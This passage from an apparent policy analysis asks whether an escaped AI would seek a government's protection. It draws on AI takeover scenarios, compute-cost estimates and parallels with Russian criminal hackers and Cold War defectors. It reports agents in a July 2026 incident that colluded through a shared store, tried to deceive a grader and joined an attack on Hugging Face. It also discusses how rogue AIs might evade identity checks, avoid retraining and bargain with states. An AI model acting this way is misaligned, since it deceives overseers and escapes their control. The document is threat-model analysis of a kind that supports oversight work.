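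A ministry might not be able to tell whether a model is stolen or sheltered by using it. During the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic treats these as ordinary errors. A ministry that saw the same behaviour in a stolen model would struggle to tell a mistake from sabotage, and it couldn't ask the developer for help.

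An AI could be more dangerous when it works well. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check an AI's output less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to. They imagine a defence ministry that buys an AI to manage its military supplies. Over six months the AI reroutes deliveries and changes purchases, always with a plausible explanation. The ministry discovers the problem only in wartime, when its forward positions run short. In this example the ministry bought the AI legally and nobody suspects it of having escaped, but a stolen model could become just as hard to remove.

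A government that knew a model was on its servers, but not that the model was acting for itself, would be giving a rogue AI chips, electricity and protection from its developer. It would still be more of a victim than a host. It would become a host if officials found out and left the servers running, perhaps because the army could no longer manage without the model.

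## Whether a rogue AI would want a state's protection

An escaped AI doesn't have to go to a government. Agent-4 wrote to foreign leaders because it needed powerful allies, but U3, in Clymer's story, raised money from remote jobs, trading and scams. Whether a real system would seek a state's protection depends on its goals, how much hardware they require, and how likely a host is to betray it. Here, an AI "wants" protection if it acts to get it, whether or not it feels anything.

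### The cost of independence

Just staying in operation is fairly cheap. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, charged $5.40 an hour for an H200 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The eight-chip server described earlier would therefore cost $43.20 an hour, or about $378,000 a year. If one copy of the model can serve ten agents at once, each agent has to earn $4.32 an hour to cover the rent. Plenty of remote work pays more, although the agents would need customers day and night, and other agents competing for the same work would push the pay down.

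Growing costs far more. U3 built up the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. If they were all in one place, that many could repeat Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B in about four months. Running them for a year takes 87.6 million chip-hours, and the bill depends on the price:

- At $2 an hour it comes to about $175 million. The data company Silicon Data recorded a price just under this in January 2026, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.
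- At $2.82 it comes to about $247 million. This is the January average in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives more weight to the largest cloud companies.
- At $4.50, Nebius's price for an H100 from October, it comes to about $394 million.

The last figure is more than $1 million a day. Investigators would probably be pursuing an AI that stole that much long before it finished training anything.

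A rogue AI might not find chips to rent at any price. SemiAnalysis lists H100s for immediate rental as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* adds that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. One-year contracts were still available in April at $2.10 to $2.70 per chip per hour, typically with a quarter of the total due in advance. To rent 10,000 chips, an AI trying to stay anonymous would therefore need to pay a deposit of roughly $46 million to $59 million. Rents then kept rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the increase for H100s at 35 per cent since January.

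### Rogue AIs that fend for themselves

Alvin Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, a 2025 variation on *AI 2027* in which weaker AIs spread across the internet, gives the fullest account of how rogue AIs might operate without a host state. In the scenario, the spread begins in mid-2026, after somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. By November, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running. About 70 per cent of them only earn money, legally or illegally, and many pay part of it to the people who launched them. Another 20 per cent fight cyberwars, 7 per cent pursue miscellaneous aims, and 3 per cent aim to cause destruction.

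The rents above are one reason to doubt that so many rogue AIs could keep running. If ten shared each eight-chip server, 100,000 would need 80,000 H200s, which would cost about $3.8 billion a year to rent at Nebius's prices. Smaller models would cost less.

The rogue AIs that Ånestrand describes survive mainly because there are so many of them. Governments can't remove them all without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful first, and an AI that does online piecework and hurts nobody is a low priority. Some countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, but others welcome the labour. An AI in a country that welcomes it gets much of the benefit of being tolerated without having to make a deal with anyone.

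Ånestrand attributes the size of the scenario's money-making group partly to the resources that people gave its members at the start. The cyberwar group is the second largest because its members start with resources from states. Those governments launched the agents themselves rather than taking in fugitives, so the scenario offers little evidence about an escaped AI asking a state for help. It does suggest that an AI with a sponsor spreads faster than one without.

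The independent AIs also fall behind. They can adjust their own weights a little and improve the software around them, but they lack the chips to train a successor. In early 2027 a more capable model called Agent-2 gets loose and quickly replaces most of them. American agencies had sent it out to fight on its own, and some copies rented servers from commercial providers. One provider noticed accounts paying for very heavy workloads in cryptocurrency and realised the customer was an AI. If the provider had reported this, the authorities would probably have seized the AI and paid nothing, so somebody there copied the weights and sold access on the dark web. Any AI on rented servers gives its provider the means to do this, and it would have to change providers often without ever being certain that one was honest.

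### What a state could offer

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin argues that an independent AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources such as money, chips and allies, and that these tasks conflict. Large training runs and growing wealth attract attention, and gathering resources takes time away from self-improvement. The AI could do these tasks one at a time, but it would lose ground to rivals that never have to hide. Turchin compares it to a technology start-up that must also conceal its owners and its purpose.

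A reader objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know nothing about those at companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The reply was that these companies' data centre suppliers presumably know who the customer is. Both points are right, and together they give a rogue AI a reason to prefer a government as its patron, because a state can own the data centre, order the staff to keep quiet, and lie about what the building is for.

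A state's protection could also save the AI the cost of renting chips. The 10,000 chips draw about 12.5 megawatts, so a government that already owned them would pay roughly $11 million a year for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, although it would give up other uses of the chips. The arrangement would be legal under the host's own law, so the original developer couldn't get a local court to order a shutdown, and guards would keep its engineers out.

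A rogue AI would have something valuable to offer a state in return for protection. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a post by Mark Xu based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, considers the objection that an escaped AI is less of a threat because its developer has between 100 and a million times its resources. Xu compares the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's fortune grew twice as fast as the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. But if the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, Xu thinks that knowledge might be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than to the 0.01 per cent in cash. An escaped AI is in a similar position because its weights are the product that the developer spent its money on.

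Xu quantifies this with an imaginary company, Alpha, that spends $1 trillion training an AI called Alice. He supposes that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times that cost, that competition from a rival, Beta, would halve the total profits, and that Beta would win 10 to 50 per cent of the market. At the low end of these assumptions, the weights would be worth $50 billion to Beta. Xu gives the high end as $1.5 trillion, but half of $3 trillion, halved again for Beta's share, is $750 billion. The correction doesn't undermine his argument, because $750 billion is still a large part of what Alice cost to train.

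Xu's buyer is a company, which he notes might benefit from being in a country where export controls keep Alpha's technology out. A government under such controls could value the weights for defence as well as for profit. But a state wouldn't pay much for an escaped model if it could download one nearly as good, and each sale lowers what the next buyer will offer.

### The risks of having a host

An AI that moves into a ministry's data centre hands over its weights before the ministry has kept its side of the deal. The ministry can then copy the weights, break its promises and retrain the model to obey. Unless the AI can protect its goals from retraining, as Agent-4 can, the host may get all the value Xu describes while the AI gets nothing it wanted. The AI could keep its weights elsewhere and sell only its services, but then the government would have much less to protect.

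Hosting also makes it easier to lose most of the AI's copies at once. An independent AI with copies on twenty rented servers can lose one and keep running. If most of its copies are in a single state facility, the host can shut them down with one decision, and a coup or a deal with the developer's government can have the same result. More people also know about the facility, since engineers have to install the hardware and officials have to approve the power supply. Any of them might reveal its location to a foreign intelligence service, and foreign governments could then make demands of the host or attack the facility with missiles.

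A rogue AI could also seek protection from a patron other than a state. A company already has chips, bank accounts and lawful reasons to use both, but the police can search it. A criminal group asks fewer questions and probably has nobody who could retrain a frontier model, but it is unlikely to have thousands of spare chips. Turchin suggests the owner of a large AI company, who would make a pact with his firm's AI to take power together. That AI would only have to appear loyal, and it could keep using its developer's data centres without needing to escape or hide.

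### What the Hugging Face agents were after

These arguments assume an AI with goals beyond its current task. The most detailed evidence of what real agents do when they get around their restrictions comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

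OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them discovered that it could leave messages for others in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents were soon using the store as a message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

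Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong route. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the grading worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was using no such grader, and the agents could have submitted the calculated flags for full marks.

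An early account, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, described the motive as stealing the answers. The later investigation found that this was a motive, but usually not the main one. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, produced these labels, and the investigators had little time to check them.

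The agents were also willing to end their own runs. Several volunteered for experiments that could crash the machine they were working on or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One that still had a very large budget left reasoned that it would probably fail anyway, and agreed to stop early after other agents urged it to make the sacrifice. An agent determined to stay in existence probably wouldn't have done that. But ending one run doesn't harm the model's weights, and OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in some settings, which may explain part of their generosity. The incident is not evidence of how the same model would act if it expected OpenAI to delete every copy.

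The agents also showed little interest in finding human allies. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. An agent seeking shelter from a government would also have to approach people, and with a far bigger request, but a single veto is weak evidence of what other agents would do.

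The agents' response to being shut down is unknown. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them, and they had no chance to react. When Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day, some noticed that their passwords no longer worked and decided to wait.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the incident more as evidence of weak controls than of rebellion. According to The Indian Express's summary of their essay, the agents were still trying to finish tasks that people had given them, humans could intervene, and there is little sign so far of AI systems with lasting goals of their own. The transcripts mostly support that reading, but 66 of the 100 agents in the sample also had a broader interest in collecting logins or infrastructure that others could use. This behaviour arose from an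 ordinary task, a test that the agents couldn't pass honestly, and didn't require a wish to survive.

A future system could come to seek a state's protection in the same way if its task lasted longer. The July agents had nothing to gain from continuing to run after their test, which ended when they submitted an answer. An agent told to manage a company for ten years, or to win a war, would need to keep running, as Hayum warned in his report on sovereign agents. The July evidence does not show whether such an agent would seek protection.

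There are other reasons to be cautious about extending the findings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, running with reduced safeguards. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question that model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which is close to what anyone worried about a sheltered AI would need to know.

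### When each route looks better

A rogue AI with modest needs and plenty of time is better off without a state's protection. If it fits on one server and its purpose is to earn money or spread a message, a host state would add more danger than help. It has more reason to want a host if its purpose requires building a better successor, because that takes thousands of chips in one place for months. A company might supply the chips, but only a government could also make it legal to refuse a foreign shutdown order.

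An AI that means to bargain with a state loses leverage over time, because its weights are worth most just after it escapes, before rival developers catch up or somebody publishes an equally good model. If it hides for a year first, which might seem the cautious choice, it could find that no government needs it any more.

A rogue AI's choice of host may depend largely on how well it can resist retraining. An AI that can't protect its goals has good reason to avoid any host with engineers skilled enough to change them, and those hosts are likely to have the most chips. It might settle for a poorer state that could run it but not alter it. An AI confident of keeping its goals could go to the richest host that would accept it.

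A rogue AI could also place one copy with a government and leave others elsewhere as insurance. The outside copies would limit its losses if the host turned on it, but a host that found them would have a reason to distrust it.

Other governments can unintentionally make a state's protection more attractive to a rogue AI. In Ånestrand's scenario, they require cloud companies to check every customer's identity, and the AIs evade the checks through hacking, bribery and stolen identities. Stricter checks would make this harder and leave fewer rogue AIs at large, but those that remained would have more reason to go to a state that ignored the rules.

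## Russia and its criminal hackers

A government that took in a rogue AI would need to get useful work out of something it didn't build and couldn't fully monitor. Russia has done something similar for years with criminal hackers. It doesn't employ most of them, and they live by robbing foreigners. The authorities mostly leave them alone, and the intelligence services sometimes ask for something in return. Outsiders know about parts of this arrangement from indictments, sanctions notices, leaked messages and a few Russian trials.

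### Three ways for a state to use hackers

More than 30 countries were developing the means to attack computer networks by 2018, and they relied partly on hackers outside their own intelligence services, according to Maurer in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies* (2018). Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a book on these hackers the same year, *Cyber Mercenaries*. He distinguishes three relations between a state and its proxies, which a review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, defines as follows:

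- *Delegation* means handing a task to a proxy that the state effectively controls, much as an army hires a contractor.
- *Orchestration* means giving money or practical help to a group that shares the state's ideology and goals. Maurer's examples include the Syrian Electronic Army, which hacked opponents of the Syrian government during the civil war.
- *Sanctioning* means ignoring what the hackers do, so that the state's inaction makes their work possible. Maurer puts the 2007 attack on Estonia here, in which floods of junk traffic knocked Estonian websites offline.

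Maurer uses "sanctioning" to mean approval by silence, not economic sanctions. This is close to what tolerating a rogue AI would mean. A government that only tolerates hackers spends nothing, but it also has little say in what they do, so the principal-agent problem is at its worst. The relationship can also change. Maurer describes the Yahoo case as sanctioning followed by mobilising, because Russia first left a wanted man alone and then put him to work.

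### The Yahoo breach

Alexsey Belan was already a fugitive when Russian intelligence officers began using him. American grand juries had indicted him in 2012 and 2013 for breaking into three online retailers. In June 2013 police in a European country arrested him at the United States' request, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Interpol then asked its members, including Russia, to arrest him. These details come from a March 2017 press release by the U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*.

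The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Dmitry Dokuchaev*, gives a longer account. It accuses two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of using Belan when they could have arrested him. Dmitry Dokuchaev gave him his assignments, and Igor Sushchin was Dokuchaev's superior. Both belonged to the unit that the FBI had to contact in Moscow about cybercrime, so American requests for help in catching hackers went to the unit that was protecting Belan.

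The conspirators got into Yahoo's network in early 2014. That November and December, Belan copied at least part of a database covering more than 500 million accounts. The copy included a secret value for each account, which let the hackers forge *cookies*, the small files a web browser uses to show that someone has already logged in. They could then read a person's email without a password. The forgeries failed if the person had changed their password since Belan made his copy, because that also changed the secret value. The hackers still got into more than 6,500 accounts.

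They could also look for people by employer. Yahoo's account management tool couldn't search text, but the hackers could search the stolen database for backup email addresses at a particular company, which usually belonged to people who worked there. They could then look up those people in Yahoo's tool and break into their accounts.

The FSB gained access to the email of Russian journalists, foreign diplomats and American officials, including White House staff. It also spied on its own government, including an officer in the interior ministry's department for investigating cybercrime.

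Belan used the same access to make money. While he was stealing the database, he rigged Yahoo's search engine so that people looking for erectile dysfunction drugs landed on the website of an online pharmacy, which paid him a commission. He searched mailboxes for credit card and gift card numbers. He also forged cookies for more than 30 million accounts so that spammers could get the owners' contacts. That was over 4,000 times as many accounts as the officers opened with forged cookies, and it must have given Yahoo many more chances to notice the intrusion. The prosecutors don't say whether the officers approved of these schemes, but they say Dokuchaev sent Belan information about FSB investigations and informants, which would have helped him avoid being caught for his other crimes.

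The FSB had a strong hold on Belan because its officers could have him arrested in Russia, and he risked arrest if he left. It had almost no hold on Karim Baratov, a 22-year-old in Canada, because it could stop paying him but couldn't protect him or keep him quiet. Baratov broke into accounts at Google and other email providers for about $100 each, and Dokuchaev asked him for at least 80. Canadian police arrested Baratov in March 2017, and he pleaded guilty that November, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev, et al*. He admitted that he ran a hacking business and advertised it to Russian speakers.

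Dokuchaev may have come to the FSB much as Belan did. The Moscow newspaper RBC described him as a former hacker who agreed to work for the service to avoid prosecution for credit card fraud, according to *Indictment Details Collusion Between Cyberthief and 2 Russian Spies*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. Russia arrested him in December 2016 on suspicion of treason, and he later went to prison. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the case, heard behind closed doors, concerned leaks to the United States about the founder of a Russian payment company. If the charge was true, the FSB failed to control a former hacker even after making him an officer.

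Baratov's guilty plea supports the indictment's allegations against him, but no American court has tested the allegations against Belan and the two officers, because Russia hasn't handed them over.

### Evil Corp and the father-in-law

Evil Corp, a Moscow gang, had both family and working ties to the state. Its leader, Maksim Yakubets, brought in his brother, two cousins and his father, who had a history of money laundering. From 2014 the gang used malware called Dridex to steal online banking details. In 2017 it added *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency, puts the amount the gang extorted at $300 million. Yakubets openly drove a Lamborghini whose number plate translates as "thief", according to Rubenfeld (2019), in *Russia-Based ‘Evil Corp’ Sanctioned by U.S., Top Members Charged*.

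The US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019. It alleged that Yakubets had been working for the FSB as of 2017 and that by April 2018 he was applying for a licence to handle classified Russian information. The Russian ambassador in Washington replied that there was no proof. The sanctions list, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Feds charge Evil Corp, Russia-based creators of Dridex malware* (2019), names 17 people but links only Yakubets to the FSB. According to The Moscow Times, an FBI official said the Russian government had been helpful up to a point, so Russia may not have protected the gang consistently.

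The National Crime Agency went further in 2024, saying that before 2019 Russian intelligence had assigned Evil Corp cyberattacks and spying operations against NATO allies, and that several members had their own ties to the state. It didn't name the operations, so outsiders can't check the claim. Yakubets was the main contact, and he built or tried to build relationships with the FSB, the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU). With three possible patrons, he would have depended less on any one of them.

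Yakubets's father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, had been a senior officer in Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. Benderskiy introduced the gang to intelligence officials. After the American sanctions, he gave the gang's senior members security and made sure that the Russian authorities didn't pursue them, the agency says. The state can reach Yakubets's relatives and damage his protector's reputation, which gives him reasons to behave. But an official who wanted to arrest Yakubets would have to take on Benderskiy too.

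There is less evidence that the gang worked for the state later. *Operation Cronos continues*, an analysis by the British security company Sophos, calls the links beyond Benderskiy's protection "less clear" and notes that the known work for Russian intelligence seems to date from before the 2019 indictment. The state may have stopped using the gang once the gang was famous, or may have become better at hiding the work.

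Foreign sanctions hurt Evil Corp despite its protection in Russia. American victims could no longer legally pay it a ransom, so the gang had to hide its identity. It dropped Dridex and used a series of new ransomware programs. One of them, Phoenix Locker, brought in a single payment of $40 million, then the largest on record, but the National Crime Agency says the gang's success and influence declined overall. Its members still lived fairly openly in Russia. In December 2022 Igor Turashev, a former leader whom the United States had indicted, entered his company in a programming contest run by the Wagner mercenary group, and it came third.

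### The Conti leaks

Foreign governments had chosen what to publish about Belan and Yakubets, but a leak in 2022 exposed the internal messages of another gang, Conti. This Russian-speaking ransomware gang took at least $180 million from its victims in 2021, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government. Two days later somebody began publishing the messages, eventually more than 100,000 of them. A Ukrainian computer researcher later told CNN that he had done it.

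Most of the messages deal with running a business, such as hiring programmers, paying salaries and negotiating ransoms, but a few concern the state. In April 2021, two senior members discussed hacking the messages of someone connected with Bellingcat, an investigative group that had helped identify the FSB officers who followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. They mentioned the FSB and were interested in material about Navalny. Other messages refer to Liteyny Avenue, where the FSB has its St Petersburg headquarters. The gang's boss, who used the name Stern, also talked about an office for government work.

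The members weren't writing for outsiders, so the messages are better evidence than a press release. But criminals may exaggerate their connections to impress each other, and nobody from the FSB appears in the leak to confirm these ones. The messages suggest occasional favours more than a regular chain of command. The state would have gained information about its critics and a gang willing to threaten its enemies, while Conti kept its ransoms.

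Conti's members also had reason to believe that their freedom depended on the authorities. They avoided Russian targets, and their leaders seem to have had some contact with officials. The National Crime Agency says, without giving details, that Vitaly Kovalev, a senior figure in the closely related Trickbot gang, had a relationship with Russian intelligence. In May 2025 German federal police identified Kovalev as Stern.

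None of this gave Russia any power over a Ukrainian with access to the gang's servers. Conti's public loyalty to Russia also hurt the gang. The leak exposed its members, and the announcement made victims more worried that paying a ransom would break sanctions on Russia. The gang gave up its name within about three months, and many of its members moved to other groups.

### The arrest of REvil

Russia has occasionally withdrawn its protection. In 2021 the ransomware gang REvil extorted $11 million from the meat company JBS, then attacked Kaseya, an American software company, in an attack that spread to as many as 1,500 businesses. President Biden pressed President Putin to act. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members. It seized 20 expensive cars and more than 426 million roubles, along with dollars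 and euros, and released a video of the arrests.

The raids allowed Russia to offer the United States something it wanted while Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine. Russia invaded six weeks later, and the two countries stopped cooperating on the case.

Eight of the men went to court, mainly on charges connected with stolen payment card data rather than the attacks that had made REvil notorious. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to prison terms of four and a half to six years. The other four pleaded guilty and received five years each in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already spent in detention. Russia didn't send any of the eight to the United States.

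Even the REvil hackers imprisoned in Russia had some protection from American courts. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian REvil hacker who carried out the Kaseya attack, was outside Russia and fared much worse. Polish police arrested him in October 2021, and Poland extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison in 2024.

REvil had followed the usual rule of leaving Russia alone. Its ransomware checked a computer's language settings and shut itself down if it found Russian or certain other languages of the former Soviet Union. Such a rule takes the state little effort because the hackers enforce it themselves, and breaches are easy to spot because the victims are in Russia. But the government arrested REvil members anyway once the gang was more useful to it as a gesture to Washington. Other hackers could see from the arrests that obeying the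 rule didn't guarantee their safety, which would have given them a reason to make themselves useful to the government as well.

### Whether deniability still pays

A state may still have reasons to use criminals even if foreign investigators can name the officers behind an attack. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of Maurer's book, lists three traditional reasons for using proxies: to escape international law, to hide the state's responsibility, and to fight when the public does not want a conventional war.

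Skill may not explain why governments delegate hacking to criminals. People normally delegate work to a specialist who can do it better, but in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, the political scientist Justin Canfil points out that this explanation fits poorly if governments themselves have the best hackers. They would then have to be delegating for some other benefit. His argument is stronger for large, planned operations than for the Yahoo breach. Belan brought the FSB access to a network it wanted, and the FSB could use his skills in return for little more than a promise not to arrest him.

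Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), weighed the deniability and outside skill that proxies offer a state against the danger of losing control of them. A proxy might attack the wrong target, for example, and draw the state into a crisis it didn't want. Canfil went further in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), arguing that using proxies in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile for states.

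Russia's experience gives partial support to that view. American prosecutors publicly named the two FSB officers about three months after the Yahoo conspiracy ended, and Britain and the United States have published Yakubets's connections in detail. Russia's denials convinced few people abroad. But losing deniability did Russia fairly little harm in the Yahoo and Evil Corp cases, because the main punishments fell on individuals whom Russia could keep at home. Russia also gave up very little for what it got, and an intelligence service that can buy access to a mailbox for $100, or get into Yahoo by not arresting somebody, may keep using criminals even if everyone knows about it.

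Maurer expected that heavy consequences would push governments to tighten their control of proxy hackers, but that mild ones would only make the hackers stealthier. Evil Corp changed its name and software after 2019, which fits the second prediction.

Russia seems to have tightened its control since then, though not necessarily because of foreign pressure. In *Dark Covenant 3.0* (October 2025), the American security company Recorded Future argues that Russia has gone from passively tolerating its cybercriminals to actively managing them, an arrangement it calls "controlled impunity". Police arrest people who are embarrassing or not very useful, such as those who launder money for hackers, while important ransomware leaders with ties to the intelligence services remain largely safe. In Maurer's terms, Russia has moved from sanctioning towards orchestration.

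The evidence for this change is uneven because arrests are public, but decisions not to arrest someone usually aren't. A hacker may also stay free because he has bribed a local official or because nobody has found him. The release of four REvil members in 2025 could mean that the state wanted them back at work or that they had served their time. Neither possibility requires Russia to control what the hackers do each day, only to be able to find them when it wants something.

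A state that took in a rogue AI couldn't control it the way Russia controls its hackers. It couldn't imprison the AI, threaten its relatives or offer it the only country where it was safe from arrest, and cutting the power would stop only the copies on the state's own servers. Russia kept control of Belan because he was one person and lived in Russia. An AI with copies abroad would be more like Baratov, whom the FSB could pay but couldn't detain. But a single arrest ended Baratov's hacking, while seizing one copy of the AI would leave the others running.

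## Defectors and fugitives: German rocket engineers, Yuri Nosenko and Edward Snowden

A government can use a criminal hacker without trusting him much, because it can arrest him. Someone who arrives from a rival state is harder to judge, since he may still be working for the people he claims to have left. A government that took in a rogue AI would have the same doubt, and it would understand the AI even less than it understands a human defector. States have treated people from rival states very differently. After the Second World War, the United States gradually put German rocket engineers in charge of major projects, while the Soviet Union kept its German engineers on an island. In the 1960s the CIA locked up Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, because it believed that Moscow had sent him. Since 2013 Russia has sheltered Edward Snowden, who revealed American surveillance secrets.

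### The German rocket engineers

Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and in 1945 no other country had anything like it. Wernher von Braun led the team that developed it. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built it in an underground factory, and thousands of them died. At the end of the war, von Braun and many of his senior colleagues surrendered to the Americans.

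In July 1945 American military leaders approved Project Overcast, a secret plan to bring 350 German specialists to the United States. The official reason was to help in the war against Japan, which surrendered a few weeks later. The history website Weapons and Warfare says that the army's rocket branch could take only 100 people, because the air force and navy had long lists of their own. The government later renamed the project Operation Paperclip and eventually brought over about 1,600 specialists of all kinds.

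The army first kept von Braun's group at Fort Bliss in Texas, where they helped launch captured V-2s, and moved them to Alabama in 1950. Von Braun became an American citizen in 1955. A rocket his team developed launched the first American satellite in January 1958, and in 1960 NASA put him in charge of the centre that designed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

The Soviet Union started with less senior people. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert, ran a group of several hundred Germans in Soviet-occupied Germany. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes their main job as producing a full set of V-2 drawings and restarting production. On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move the work and the experts to Russia.

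On 22 October, Soviet forces put the engineers and their families on trains, along with specialists from other industries, more than 2,500 in all. RussianSpaceWeb, citing Russian records, gives the number of rocket specialists as 177, including 24 with doctorates, while another count gives 302. A new missile institute near Moscow, NII-88, employed 136 Germans and soon sent 73 specialists to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles to the northwest. By mid-1948, most of the institute's German rocket specialists were living there.

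On the island, the Germans answered questions from Soviet engineers and designed missiles that the Soviet Union never built. They had little contact with the main programme. After 1951 the authorities stopped giving them important work but made them wait about a year and a half before leaving, so that their knowledge would be out of date. Most went home in June 1952, and Gröttrup and about 20 others followed in November 1953.

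The delay made sense because British and American intelligence were waiting to question the Germans. By June 1953 the CIA had a 41-page account of the work on the island, *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island* (1953). It probably drew on people who had returned, who could say much more about the island than about the missiles Soviet engineers were building elsewhere.

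Both methods worked. The Soviet Union gave up the Germans' later work, but it had capable engineers of its own under Sergei Korolev, and it launched the first satellite almost four months before the Americans did. The United States got more from its Germans, but officials had to overlook what some of the engineers had done in the war. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed production at the V-2 factory, later managed the Saturn V programme. In 1984 he left the country and renounced his citizenship to avoid a court case about his use of forced labour.

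### The defector the CIA locked up

Yuri Nosenko was a captain in the KGB, the Soviet security service. In June 1962, while guarding a Soviet delegation in Geneva, he offered the CIA information for about $250, which he needed to replace missing money. He gave his two CIA interviewers a lead to a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. One of them, Tennent Bagley, cabled Washington that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides".

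Bagley changed his mind after returning to Washington, although he later denied ever believing Nosenko. The CIA already had another KGB defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, who claimed that the KGB was deceiving the West on an enormous scale and would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, agreed. Critics inside the agency later called this theory the "Monster Plot".

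Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, during Oswald's years in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. If Moscow had sent Nosenko, his account might have been a lie to hide a Soviet role in the murder. Bagley, his CIA case officer, had promised him $60,000 and a salary of $25,000 a year, but the CIA locked him up that April.

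John Hart, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the case in 1976, described Nosenko's confinement to the House Select Committee on Assassinations (HSCA) in 1978. According to HSCA's *Testimony of John Hart*, the CIA copied the conditions in which the KGB had held an American professor in Moscow. Nosenko had to get up at six, could not lie down during the day, and at first had nothing to read. The guards wore earphones when they watched television so that he wouldn't hear it. The CIA held him for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them.

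Interrogation didn't settle whether Nosenko was a genuine defector because the interrogators had already decided that he wasn't. They wanted a confession and took his denials as part of the deception. They used the polygraph, which records physical signs of stress, mainly to frighten him. Before the first test, the examiner attached an extra device and claimed that it would read his brainwaves. The CIA had told the examiner in advance to say that Nosenko had failed. In October 1966 Nosenko spent more than 28 hours on the machine over several days, and during one break the staff left him strapped to the chair for four hours. According to notes in Bagley's handwriting, the tests could supply details for "fabricating an ostensible Nosenko confession".

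Nosenko's answers contained contradictions, but they had innocent explanations. He drank four or five whiskies on his way to each meeting in Geneva and scored well below average on a memory test. The CIA also treated Bagley's notes as transcripts, although Bagley didn't speak fluent Russian. Another Soviet defector compared the notes with the tapes and quickly found about 150 discrepancies. The CIA accused Nosenko of lying about graduating from a famous military academy, but he had only said that he attended a naval preparatory school with a similar name. He did lie about his rank, which a real defector might do to seem more important and a false one might do to gain access.

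Checking Nosenko's information didn't settle the matter either, although much of it was accurate. He described a listening system in the American embassy in Moscow, and when workers tore out the walls they found 52 microphones, 42 of them still in use. Those who suspected him argued that the KGB had given the microphones away to make him believable. CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), Hart's declassified review, describes a loose precedent. Many officers believed the KGB had sacrificed several of its own operations in Germany so that its agent Heinz Felfe could expose them and win promotion in West German intelligence. Hart saw no precedent for giving away anything as sensitive as the microphones. But if the KGB might use even excellent information as bait, accurate information could not clear Nosenko.

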